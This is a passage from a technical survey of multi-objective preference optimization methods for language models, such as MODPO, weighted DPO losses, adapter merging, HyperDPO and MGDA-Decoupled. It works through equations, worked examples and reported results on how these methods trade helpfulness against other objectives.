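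Tsoi and Dönmez paired helpfulness with seven other objectives. Four came from HelpSteer, where people rated the answers, and three from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 did. For verbosity, they trained one series of models towards longer answers and, by reversing the sign of the margin, another towards shorter ones. Each model had seven billion parameters and answered 400 new prompts. The researchers scored the answers with ArmoRM, a public reward model with separate outputs for 19 objectives. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM.

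The table gives the number of weights at which a model's average scores on both objectives were higher than the reference model's. The last column repeats the count for answers generated with repetition control, explained below.

| Objective paired with helpfulness | Correlation | Conflict rate | Both scores higher | Both higher, with repetition control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (HelpSteer) | 0.981 | 0.027 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
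| Coherence (HelpSteer) | 0.911 | 0.067 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Complexity (HelpSteer) | 0.095 | 0.202 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Longer answers (HelpSteer) | −0.162 | 0.226 | 1 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Shorter answers (HelpSteer) | 0.162 | 0.774 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | 0.854 | 0.181 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Instruction-following (UltraFeedback) | 0.879 | 0.164 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Truthfulness (UltraFeedback) | 0.810 | 0.192 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

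Tsoi and Dönmez use a stricter count of two weights for complexity and none for shorter answers, presumably because the other gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

Correctness and coherence behaved as expected from both measurements. With a helpfulness weight of 0.1, the correctness score rose from 0.636 to 0.706 and helpfulness from 0.621 to 0.702. Helpfulness improved more at this weight than at 0.8, where it reached 0.668. For such a pair, the weight doesn't control the balance between the objectives, and a single model serves both.

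Shorter answers did trade off against helpfulness. At a weight of 0.1, the model's answers averaged 41 words, compared with 202 for the reference model, and helpfulness fell to 0.573. At 0.8, helpfulness rose to 0.696, but the answers were slightly longer than the reference model's and ArmoRM rated them more verbose.

Both measurements appeared to fail on UltraFeedback. The correlations were above 0.8 and the conflict rates below 0.2, yet every model scored lower than the reference model on the second objective.

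### Long, repetitive answers and the scores

The UltraFeedback models also wrote far too much. The worst averaged 972 words per answer, against 234 for the reference model, and 97 percent of its answers repeated some sequence of four tokens (words or parts of words). Tsoi and Dönmez used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and can make a model repeat itself.

They then generated new answers from the same models, with a penalty on repeated tokens and a ban on repeating any four-token sequence. Answers became about half as long on average. The average scores moved by less than 0.01 on HelpSteer, but on UltraFeedback they rose by 0.137 for helpfulness and 0.125 for the second objective. Honesty and instruction-following improved together with helpfulness at every weight, and only truthfulness still got worse.

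The average change on HelpSteer was small, but the result for helpfulness and longer answers reversed. Under repetition control, the reference model's helpfulness score fell slightly while the scores of the models trained towards longer answers rose, so the pair improved together at all six weights instead of only one. Judged by these scores, the conflict rate predicted joint improvement better than the correlation did. Every pair with a conflict rate below 0.25 improved together, except for truthfulness. The correlation had the wrong sign for verbosity, as it was negative for longer answers and positive for shorter ones.

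It is unclear how much the answers improved with repetition control. Repetition control changes an answer's length, wording and content at once, and ArmoRM scored the answers both with and without it. Tsoi and Dönmez say the scores may have risen because the answers improved or because ArmoRM gives repetitive text lower scores.

Length could also be inflating the new scores. Wang and colleagues report that most of ArmoRM's objectives correlate strongly with verbosity. They subtract a penalty for this before combining the objectives into one overall score, but the separate scores that Tsoi and Dönmez compare don't seem to include that penalty. Under repetition control, the UltraFeedback models still averaged 270 to 397 words, against 114 for the reference model. Their honesty scores were only 0.013 to 0.018 higher, a gain small enough that length alone might explain it. The problem is not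 specific to ArmoRM. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 between reward and answer length on a standard test set for the reward models it examines.

Some independent evidence suggests that the UltraFeedback objectives are compatible, although it also relies on reward models as judges. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, trained MODPO on UltraFeedback with equal weights, starting from a newer eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Helpfulness rose from 0.580 to 0.618, honesty from 0.304 to 0.348 and truthfulness from 0.189 to 0.233. Helpfulness and honesty also rose when they trained only on pairs where the two conflicted.

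Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that the measurements work for human ratings but not for AI ratings, and suggest that GPT-4's ratings correlate more strongly with length than people's do. That is plausible, but the training setups also differed. The HelpSteer models started from Llama 2 and trained for 1,000 steps, while the UltraFeedback models started from Alpaca and trained for 400. Each model was also trained only once, so how much the scores vary between random seeds is unknown.

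To test the effect of the conflict rate more directly, Tsoi and Dönmez retrained the scorer that supplies the instruction-following margin, using only conflicting pairs. At helpfulness weights of 0.1 and 0.2, the models then scored slightly above the reference model on instruction-following and at or below it on helpfulness. This is close to a trade-off. However, their answers averaged 212 and 270 words, compared with more than 700 when the scorer was trained on all pairs, so length may again account for much of the difference.

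A conflict rate also ignores how far apart the two answers are. Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, include this in a test for a related question: will plain DPO on one preference worsen a second, numerically scored criterion? Their ratio is

$$\rho = \frac{(1-p)\,\bar g_{\mathrm{agree}}}{p\,\bar g_{\mathrm{conflict}}}$$

where $p$ is the conflict rate and each $\bar g$ is the average gap on the second criterion, taken over the agreeing or the conflicting pairs. A ratio below 1 predicts harm. If 30 percent of pairs conflict with an average gap of 5, and the rest agree with an average gap of 1, the ratio is about 0.47, so a minority of conflicts would dominate. The prediction was right on all six of their datasets. However, conflicts made up at least 56 percent of the pairs in five of these and 2.5 percent in the sixth, so counting conflicts would have given the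 same six answers.

### Reusing trained models at new weights

Where objectives do conflict, a developer needs models that make different trade-offs. Tsoi and Dönmez studied how to fill the gaps between trained models, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the two objectives and a setup modelled on Zhou and colleagues' safety experiment. They trained a fine set of models at helpfulness weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and a coarse set at 0, 0.5 and 1. For comparison, they trained models at the target weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

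Nearest-model selection simply uses the trained model whose weight is closest to the target. Merging creates a new model by averaging the two neighbours on either side. This is cheap because the training method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original model unchanged and learns a small add-on called an adapter. If the target lies a fraction $\lambda$ of the way from the lower weight to the upper one, the merged adapter is

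$$\theta_{\mathrm{merge}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\mathrm{lower}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\mathrm{upper}}$$

Every target was halfway between two weights in the fine set, so $\lambda$ was always 0.5.

The reward and cost models from *Safe RLHF* scored the answers, and a higher cost means more harm. The table shows each method's average distance from the directly trained models. It leaves out the target of 0.5 because the coarse set already contains it. The last column counts the comparisons, two per target, in which the researchers detected no difference from direct training.

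| Method | Reward gap | Cost gap | No detected difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest model, fine set | 1.06 | 2.32 | 2 of 10 |
| Nearest model, coarse set | 2.01 | 2.79 | 1 of 8 |
| Merging two neighbours from the fine set | 1.11 | 1.18 | 5 of 10 |

Between helpfulness weights of 0 and 1, the average reward rose from −2.24 to 8.48 and the average cost from −2.37 to 13.20. Merging was therefore off by about a tenth of the reward range and slightly less than a tenth of the cost range, while coarse selection was off by almost a fifth of each range.

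The figures for fine selection depend on an arbitrary choice that merging avoids. Each target was equally far from two trained weights, and Tsoi and Dönmez always took the lower one. Their published scores imply that taking the upper one would have doubled the average reward gap to about 2.1 and reduced the cost gap to about 0.8.

The merged models' largest errors on reward, 1.55 at a helpfulness weight of 0.7 and 2.06 at 0.9, may come partly from noise in the directly trained models they were compared with. The reward of the directly trained models generally rose with the helpfulness weight, but it fell between 0.6 and 0.7 and between 0.8 and 0.9. Every merged model scored between its two neighbours, so none could have matched these dips. A merged model with a large error is also not always worse. At 0.7, its reward was 1.55 higher than the directly trained model's, and its cost was only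 0.27 higher.

Still, a merged model is not guaranteed to behave like one trained at the target weight, because merging never evaluates the MODPO loss there. *Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a two-parameter model. The optimum is $(1, 1)$ for one objective and $(3, -1)$ for the other. Averaging these gives $(2, 0)$, but the best point for equal weights is $(2, -0.6)$, because the second objective is more sensitive to the second parameter. If the two starting models are instead trained on 40/60 and 60/40 mixtures of the objectives, their average is about $(2, -0.58)$. The example favours merging neighbouring MODPO models over merging two single-objective models, although Xie and colleagues trained their language models with explicit rewards.

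The result also depends on how the adapters are averaged. A LoRA adapter stores two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, and changes the model by their product $BA$. Tsoi and Dönmez average adapters "tensor by tensor", which suggests they average $A$ and $B$ separately. This generally gives a different result from averaging the products, because it adds terms that combine one model's $A$ with the other's $B$ (*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, 2026). Tsoi and Dönmez did not test whether averaging the products would come closer to direct training.

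### Changing the weights after deployment

A developer who has trained a family of MODPO models can therefore change the trade-off later without more training, by switching adapters or merging two of them. The result is approximate, and the error can move the average cost across zero, the cost model's boundary between safe and unsafe answers. At a target weight of 0.1, the directly trained model had an average cost of 2.53, the merged model −0.29, and the model chosen by fine selection −2.37.

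Tsoi and Dönmez recommend training directly at a weight when a model's exact behaviour at that weight matters. They also suggest choosing among existing models by their measured scores instead of their weights. Behaviour didn't change evenly with weight, as average cost rose by about 4.5 between weights of 0 and 0.2 but by only 1.4 between 0.8 and 1. A developer who cares most about harmlessness would do better to train more models near the low end of the weight range than to space them evenly.

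Nobody has shown that this works for more than two objectives. With three, covering the weights in steps of 0.2 would require 21 models instead of six, and a target weighting would usually lie between three of them. Other methods account for different weights during training. *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) optimizes mixtures of adapters directly, and MO-ODPO, from *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (2025), trains a single model that takes the weights as input.

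## Training on weighted preference labels without a reward model

MODPO needs a reward model for every objective but one. If raters have compared answers on each objective separately, a trainer can use only their labels. The trainer either weights the labels inside one DPO loss or trains a DPO model on each objective's labels and combines the models. These methods are simpler than MODPO, and some need far fewer training runs, but most optimize something other than a weighted sum of rewards.

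### Weighting the losses

The most direct approach is to compute the ordinary DPO loss on each objective's labels and add up the results. Zhou and colleagues, who used it as a baseline for MODPO, call it DPO loss weighting:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LW}}(\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta; \mathcal{D}_k)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_k$ contains the pairs with labels on objective $k$. The weights multiply the losses and appear nowhere else, so the trained model has one fixed trade-off, and changing the weights requires retraining.

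To see the effect on a single pair, take two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with a label on every objective. Let $Y_k$ be 1 if $y_1$ wins on objective $k$ and 0 if it loses, and let $z$ be the implicit reward of $y_1$ minus that of $y_2$. As *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* sets out, the DPO loss is then a cross-entropy between the label and the model's own preference $\sigma(z)$, and its gradient is $(\sigma(z) - Y_k)\nabla_\theta z$. Weighting the losses gives

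$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LW}} = \Big(\sigma(z) - \sum_k w_k Y_k\Big)\nabla_\theta z$$

Training starts at $z = 0$, where $\sigma(z) = 0.5$. If two objectives both favour $y_1$, the factor in front is −0.5. If they disagree and the one favouring $y_1$ has a weight of 0.8, the factor shrinks to −0.3. With equal weights it is zero, and the pair has no effect on the model at all. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) describes this cancellation for opposite labels on the same pair and adds that it skews DPO towards the majority opinion. (Other methods combine the objectives' gradients in ways meant to handle such conflicts.)

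For the pair with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the loss is lowest at $\sigma(z) = 0.8$, or $z \approx 1.39$. This value depends only on the weights, so it would be the same whether $y_1$ were slightly worse or far worse on the second objective.

### Mixing labels is not mixing rewards

The same problem remains when many raters label each pair, so that the labels do carry information about the size of the gap. Let $\Delta r_k$ be the lead of $y_1$ on objective $k$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a share $\sigma(\Delta r_k)$ of raters prefers $y_1$ on that objective. The expected weighted loss is

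$$-\bar p \log \sigma(z) - (1-\bar p)\log \sigma(-z), \qquad \bar p = \sum_k w_k\, \sigma(\Delta r_k)$$

and its minimum is at $\sigma(z) = \bar p$. Loss weighting therefore averages preference probabilities. MORLHF and MODPO average the rewards themselves and aim for $z = \sum_k w_k \Delta r_k$. Since $\sigma$ is a curve and not a straight line, the two rules give different answers.

Suppose answer B gives working instructions for making a poison, so it leads answer A by 1 point on helpfulness but trails it by 10 on harmlessness. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, B's weighted reward lead under MORLHF is $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 10 = -1.2$, so A is better. Loss weighting averages the preference probabilities instead. Since $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.731 and $\sigma(-10)$ is about 0.00005, the average is $0.8 \times 0.731 + 0.2 \times 0.00005 \approx 0.585$, which is above one half, so B is better.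 With $\beta = 0.5$, loss weighting would roughly double B's probability relative to A's, while MORLHF would divide it by about 11.

| Helpfulness weight | B's lead when rewards are averaged | Averaged probability of preferring B | B's lead when labels are averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −4.5 | 0.366 | −0.55 |
| 0.7 | −2.3 | 0.512 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | −1.2 | 0.585 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.658 | 0.65 |
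| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.695 | 0.82 |

As the helpfulness weight rises, the preferred answer changes from A to B at about 0.68 if the trainer averages labels and at about 0.91 if the trainer averages rewards. Between these two weights, the model learns to prefer B under label averaging but A under reward averaging.

The difference is small when the reward gaps are small, because $\sigma(z)$ is close to the straight line $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{z}{4}$ near zero. If B trailed by 1 on harmlessness instead of 10, averaging rewards would give a lead of 0.6 and averaging labels a lead of 0.57. The two rules also give nearly the same result when one objective has almost all the weight or when B's lead is about the same on every objective. With exactly two objectives and equal weights, they always favour the same answer, though not by the same amount, because for reward gaps $a$ and $b$, $\sigma(a) + \sigma(b)$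 exceeds 1 only if $a + b$ is positive.

Averaging labels limits each objective's influence to its weight, so an objective with a weight of 0.2 can move the averaged probability by at most 0.2, however large the gap between the two answers. At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, any answer that leads by more than about 0.51 on helpfulness is preferred, no matter how harmful it is. This is a serious fault when safety has the lower weight and a few answers are far more harmful than the rest.

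Averaging probabilities is less sensitive to errors in large reward gaps, which preference labels measure poorly. A gap of −10 means that about one rater in 22,000 would choose B, and no realistic dataset could distinguish that from a gap of −8. In the example, averaging rewards favours B if the harmlessness gap is −3 (4.7 percent of raters choose B) and A if it is −5 (0.7 percent), so a modest error in the scorer can reverse the result. The averaged probability hardly changes, from 0.594 to 0.586. Averaging rewards is the better rule if the trainer trusts the sizes of the gaps, but it is riskier if a scorer had to extrapolate them.

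### Averaging single-objective models

DPO soups move the weights out of the loss altogether. The trainer runs plain DPO once per objective, which gives models with parameters $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_n$, and then averages them:

$$\theta_w = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\, \theta_k$$

The weights are applied only after training, so a user can change them without retraining. Adding an objective takes one more DPO run, and the existing models can stay as they are.

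Averaging parameters comes closer to averaging rewards than weighting the losses does. At its optimum, each single-objective model has an implicit reward equal to $r_k$, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. If a model's log-probabilities changed in exact proportion to its parameters, averaging the parameters would also average the implicit rewards, giving the MORLHF solution. On the pair above, the averaged model would favour A by 1.2. Real networks are not linear, so this holds only approximately, and probably less well the further the models have moved from their common starting point.

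Li and colleagues found that the Pareto fronts of DPO soups and MODPO both fell as more pairs had conflicting labels. When 90 percent of pairs conflicted, the DPO soups scored close to the original model without any preference training. Under the linear approximation, a possible reason for the soups' decline is that opposite labels produce nearly opposite changes to the parameters, which cancel in the average. Li and colleagues saw the same decline when they started from Llama 2, which scored higher on both objectives than the Alpaca model in their main experiment.

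MODPO beat both DPO soups and loss weighting in a test that measured rewards. MODPO optimizes rewards, so the test would have put loss weighting at a disadvantage even with perfect training.

### Lambda-weighted listwise DPO

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, extend loss weighting from pairs to longer lists of answers. Their method, λ-DPO, takes $N$ answers to a prompt and turns the model's implicit rewards into a probability for each one:

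$$P_\theta(y_i \mid x) = \frac{\big(\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)\big)^{\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \big(\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j \mid x)\big)^{\beta}}$$

Each objective $k$ supplies a target distribution $p^{(k)}$ over the same answers, with more probability on the better ones. The objective weights, here called $\lambda$, mix these targets, and training fits the model to the mixture:

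$$q_\lambda = \lambda_1\, p^{(1)} + \dots + \lambda_m\, p^{(m)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_\lambda(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[-\sum_i q_\lambda(y_i \mid x)\, \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x)\Big]$$

With two answers and fixed weights, λ-DPO is the same as the loss weighting described above. With longer lists, it still averages the objectives' target probabilities. Averaging rewards would instead raise each target to the power of its weight, multiply the results together, and rescale them. An answer with near-zero probability under one objective would then still have near-zero probability, whereas in λ-DPO's average it can keep most of the probability it has under the other objectives.

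Sun and colleagues draw a new $\lambda$ at random during training and write that a user can later adjust $\lambda$ to get a different trade-off without retraining. Their equations don't support this, because $P_\theta$ depends only on the prompt, the answers and the parameters. Nothing in the loss or the training procedure passes $\lambda$ to the model, so a user has no way to enter a new value after training.

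Nor does the random sampling teach the model a range of trade-offs. The loss is linear in $\lambda$, and $P_\theta$ doesn't contain $\lambda$, so the average over $\lambda$ applies only to the weights:

$$\mathbb{E}_\lambda\Big[-\sum_i \sum_k \lambda_k\, p^{(k)}(y_i \mid x) \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x)\Big] = -\sum_i \Big(\sum_k \mathbb{E}[\lambda_k]\, p^{(k)}(y_i \mid x)\Big) \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

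If $\lambda$ is uniform over all weightings of $m$ objectives, every $\mathbb{E}[\lambda_k]$ is $1/m$, so the expected loss equals the loss with fixed, equal weights, and the sampling only adds noise to the gradients. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the same effect in reinforcement learning, where training a network without giving it the weights averages over them, and uses such a network as its non-controllable baseline.

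The same reasoning applies to a refinement by Sun and colleagues, which samples $\lambda$ from a learned schedule that favours weightings with higher predicted benchmark scores. They list ten candidate weightings, with sampling probabilities from 8.2 to 10.8 percent. The candidates average about 0.20 for helpfulness, 0.23 for honesty, 0.32 for instruction-following and 0.25 for fluency. Training with these averages as fixed weights would have the same expected loss.

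Sun and colleagues trained four chat models, with one to eight billion parameters each, on UltraFeedback and tested them on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. They did not measure control. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Plain DPO | λ-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.69 | 46.23 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 36.84 | 39.95 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.44 | 63.26 |
| Qwen2 7B | 60.52 | 61.49 |

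λ-DPO was better on average for all four models, but mixing objectives accounts for little of the gain. On the smallest Llama model, λ-DPO with all the weight on a single objective averaged between 45.53 and 45.78, which is already about 2 points above plain DPO. Equal weights added another 0.45 to 0.70 points, and the learned schedule 0.59 more. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from using whole lists of graded answers, or from some other difference in training. The four single-objective models also scored within 0.25 points of each other, so these benchmarks would hardly register a change in the trade-off. To get those four models, Sun and colleagues had to train each one separately.

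### HyperDPO: giving the model the weights

For one model to serve many trade-offs, the weights have to be an input. Ren, Xiao and colleagues, in *HyperDPO*, published such a method in October 2024 and later revised it under the name COS-DPO. The central part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Hyper}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, w);\, \mathcal{D}_k\big)\right]$$

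At each step, the trainer draws weights $w$ from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random numbers that add up to one. It multiplies the losses by these weights, as in loss weighting, and also gives the weights to the model along with the prompt. Giving the model the weights prevents the collapse in λ-DPO, where averaging over $w$ reduces to one set of weights, because the model can now fit a different mixture of labels for each $w$.

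Ren and colleagues developed Hyper Prompt Tuning for language models. Small networks convert the objectives' weights into two matrices, whose product is a mask that rescales eight trainable vectors. These vectors act as artificial tokens at the start of the prompt. The technique leaves the language model's architecture unchanged, and the developer can set the weights to any values, including ones not used in training.

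The original version also had a penalty that pushes the losses on the objectives into proportion with the weights, to reach concave parts of the Pareto front that a weighted sum misses. The revised version makes this penalty optional.

HyperDPO offers another control after training. The loss depends on $\beta$ only through the product of $\beta$ and the model's change from the reference model, so doubling $\beta$ halves the optimal change. A developer can get the same effect without retraining by mixing the two models' scores for each answer:

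$$s_{c\beta} = \Big(1 - \frac{1}{c}\Big)s_{\mathrm{ref}} + \frac{1}{c}\,s_{\beta}$$

Here $s$ is a log-probability or a ranking score, and a larger $c$ keeps the model closer to the reference. Ren and colleagues demonstrated this on a search-ranking task. The formula applies to whole answers, but a language model generates one token at a time, so mixing its scores at each token would only approximate the formula.

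The language-model experiments used PKU-SafeRLHF, with 83,400 pairs labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. Ren and colleagues compared methods at 11 weight settings, starting from GPT-2 and from the reproduced seven-billion-parameter Alpaca. They summarized each front by its hypervolume (larger is better), which is the area between the front and a fixed point with bad scores on both objectives.

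| Method | GPT-2: hypervolume | GPT-2: hours | Alpaca: hypervolume | Alpaca: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss weighting | 0.177 | 4.2 | 0.1687 | 26.2 |
| DPO soups | 0.184 | 0.8 | 0.1427 | 4.8 |
| HyperDPO | 0.194 | 0.4 | 0.1689 | 2.4 |

Loss weighting took 11 training runs, DPO soups two and HyperDPO one, and training time was roughly proportional to the number of runs. On Alpaca, HyperDPO matched loss weighting, which is a good result for a single model that has to cover every trade-off.

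The hypervolumes are less impressive in absolute terms. They measure how well each model predicts held-out labels, using cross-entropy as the error on both axes and (1.1, 1.1) as the bad point. If this error is the DPO loss, the reference model scores $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ on each objective before any training, because it gives every pair even odds. That point alone covers an area of $(1.1 - 0.693)^2 \approx 0.166$. In that case, HyperDPO and loss weighting improved only slightly on the reference model on Alpaca, and DPO soups did worse than the reference model. Ren and colleagues report that soups can collapse at some combinations of weights.

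A model that predicts labels well also may not write good answers, since it can rank a pair correctly and still be more likely to write the worse one. Cross-entropy on labels favours methods that average labels, just as a test on rewards favours methods that average rewards. Ren and colleagues left MODPO out of the main language-model comparison because its training became unstable at small weights, possibly due to a bad interaction with the trainable prompt tokens.

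The ranking experiment gives more convincing evidence about scale, with 10,000 search queries, five objectives and a small transformer that ranks web pages. HyperDPO's hypervolume was 0.00204, compared with 0.00165 for loss weighting, 0.00147 for DPO soups and 0.00126 for MODPO. Training HyperDPO took 67 minutes, compared with 244, 101 and 451 minutes for the other methods, in the same order. HyperDPO also did best on the relevance ranking that the base model had already learned, so it didn't gain its lead on the new objectives by doing worse on the original one.

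Eight months before HyperDPO, Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, trained a DPO model that takes the objective weights as input. They placed the weights deeper in the network than HyperDPO does, inside each layer's adapter, so changing the weights directly changes every adapted layer. Each adapter has the form $U \Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix. Eight of its diagonal entries are ordinary trained parameters, and the rest are the objective weights multiplied by a trained scaling factor.

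On BeaverTails, Zhong and colleagues measured how often each model's implicit reward ranked a labelled pair correctly. They weighted accuracy by the objective weights and averaged it over settings. Panacea scored 65.3 percent and averaged single-objective models scored 64.1 percent when both started from Llama 2, compared with 63.9 and 63.2 percent when both started from the original Llama. With conciseness as a third objective, the scores were about 65 and 64 percent. Panacea's gains were small, and much smaller than those it showed with reinforcement learning on explicit rewards.

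Zhong and colleagues also prove that Panacea recovers the entire Pareto front if the model is flexible enough. When the objectives are DPO losses, this front describes the trade-offs between errors in predicting each objective's labels. A perfectly trained Panacea or HyperDPO model would still average labels, and on the poison example it would switch to the harmful answer at a helpfulness weight of 0.68.

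### Who produced the labels

None of these methods fits a reward model, but several of the experiments used a reward model or another AI system to produce the labels.

| Experiment | Source of the labels | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues: loss weighting and soups against MODPO | Public reward and cost models | Scores from the same two models |
| Sun and colleagues: λ-DPO | GPT-4 ratings | Accuracy on benchmarks |
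| Ren and colleagues: language models | People, with AI assistance | Error in predicting held-out labels |
| Ren and colleagues: search ranking | Clicks, time spent on pages, quality scores and relevance labels | Ranking quality on each signal |
| Zhong and colleagues: DPO version of Panacea | People; for conciseness, answer length | Accuracy in predicting labels |

Sun and colleagues describe their targets as human preference distributions, but the ratings in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4. They also call their fourth objective fluency, whereas UltraFeedback's four are instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues combined the judgements of more than 28 annotators with those of an AI system, which *Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) identifies as GPT-4. Language models also wrote most of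 the dataset's prompts.

GPT-4 is an auxiliary reward model when it rates answers for training, even if no scorer runs during training. Its ratings contain information that the weighted losses discard. If GPT-4 gives one answer 5 for helpfulness and 1 for honesty, a trainer can instead weight and add those scores, compare the answers' totals to get a single preference, and run plain DPO. This averages scores instead of labels, but it requires a new run for each set of weights. It doesn't work with labels from people who only compared answers, because there are no scores to weight.

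Labeling every pair on every objective is also expensive, because the cost grows in proportion to the number of objectives. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* tries to reduce this cost by choosing which objective to label on which pair. Its method, OGC-DPO, prioritizes labels that are predicted to contradict the current model. Each round produced 3,000 candidate pairs, so covering the five HelpSteer objectives would take 15,000 labels, and the budget was 300. With two objectives, on PKU-SafeRLHF, OGC-DPO raised the average reward of a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model to 10.72, compared with 9.37 for random selection. With five objectives, on HelpSteer, OGC-DPO scored 69.55 and random selection 69.46, a difference smaller than the variation between evaluation runs.

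## Reward-free methods for objectives that conflict

Weighting the DPO losses sets how much each objective counts, but a training step on the weighted sum can improve one objective and worsen another. Several methods are designed to avoid this without a reward model. MGDA-Decoupled and CAGrad-Clip change how the objectives' gradients are combined, while MOPO sets minimum levels for all objectives but one.

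### How a weighted sum trades one loss for another

Let $g_k$ be the gradient of the DPO loss on objective $k$. If the parameters move by $-\eta d$, with a small step size $\eta$, that loss changes by about $-\eta\, g_k \cdot d$. The loss therefore falls if $g_k \cdot d$ is positive and rises if it is negative.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and its two losses have gradients $g_1 = (2, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted gradient is $d = (1.4, 0.2)$. Then $g_1 \cdot d = 2.8$ and $g_2 \cdot d = -1.2$, so a small gradient descent step lowers the first loss and raises the second. The weighted loss still falls, which hides the increase in the second loss. Replacing $d$ with $(0.2, 0.6)$ would lower both losses, by 0.4 each per unit of step size.

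There isn't always an update that improves both objectives. If two objectives have opposite labels on a single pair, their DPO gradients point in opposite directions, so any step that lowers one loss raises the other. Directions that lower both losses exist only because a batch contains many pairs, which affect the parameters in different ways. Combining gradients more carefully can prevent some avoidable increases in either loss, but it can't determine which of two answers is better when the objectives rank them differently.

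### MGDA-Decoupled: allowing for each objective's progress

The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Jean-Antoine Désidéri proposed in 2012, looks for a direction that improves every objective. It chooses the coefficients that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

$$\min_{c_i \ge 0,\; \sum_i c_i = 1} \Big\| \sum_i c_i\, g_i \Big\|$$

The shortest combination has a positive dot product with every gradient unless it is zero, in which case no direction improves all the losses. In the example above, the coefficients are 0.4 and 0.6, which give the direction $(0.2, 0.6)$.

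MGDA has a weakness when objectives progress at different rates. An objective that is almost finished has a tiny gradient, so putting nearly all the weight on it makes the combination short. Training then stalls while the other objectives still have far to go. To correct this, Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-Decoupled*, divide each gradient by its loss $\mathcal{L}_i$ when they choose the coefficients, then apply those coefficients to the original gradients:

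$$c = \arg\min_{c_i \ge 0,\; \sum_i c_i = 1} \Big\| \sum_i c_i\, \frac{g_i}{\mathcal{L}_i} \Big\|, \qquad d = \sum_i c_i\, g_i$$

The ratio $\mathcal{L}_i / \|g_i\|$ roughly estimates how far an objective is from its optimum, and objectives further away get larger coefficients.

The first test of MGDA-Decoupled was a two-parameter problem in which both losses have the same optimum but one is much steeper. MGDA-Decoupled reached the optimum in 265 steps, while a version that scales every gradient to unit length took 319 and equal fixed weights took 1,201. Plain MGDA stalled. Because the shared optimum leaves no trade-off to handle, this problem only tests speed.

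The change also removes MGDA's guarantee. If the losses in the earlier example are $\mathcal{L}_1 = 1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2 = 0.5$, the coefficients are 0.6 and 0.4, and the update direction is $(0.8, 0.4)$, which lowers the first loss by 1.6 and raises the second by 0.4. The update is a shared descent direction only for the scaled gradients, though Vári-Kakas and colleagues describe their method as finding one. The difference is probably small early in training, because every DPO loss starts at $\log 2$ and the method matches plain MGDA when the losses are equal.

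Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained two small language models on the four objectives in UltraFeedback. GPT-4o compared the models' answers with the highest-rated answer to each prompt in the dataset. The overall net win rate (wins minus losses) rose by 2.3 percentage points for the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model and by 4.7 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Little of this gain came from the new way of combining gradients. On Gemma, MGDA-Decoupled's net win rate on each objective was 0.3 to 0.7 points higher than with equal fixed weights, and the researchers tested statistical significance only against the starting model. They also ran plain DPO on the sum of the four ratings. MGDA-Decoupled beat this by 1.1 to 2.5 points on three objectives and trailed it by 0.4 points on honesty. The researchers point out that UltraFeedback's objectives overlap, and they expect larger gains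 where objectives conflict more, as helpfulness and harmlessness do.

MGDA-Decoupled takes no objective weights, so users cannot set the trade-off between objectives. They get one fixed compromise, which depends on the data and the course of training.

### CAGrad-Clip: correcting a weighted gradient

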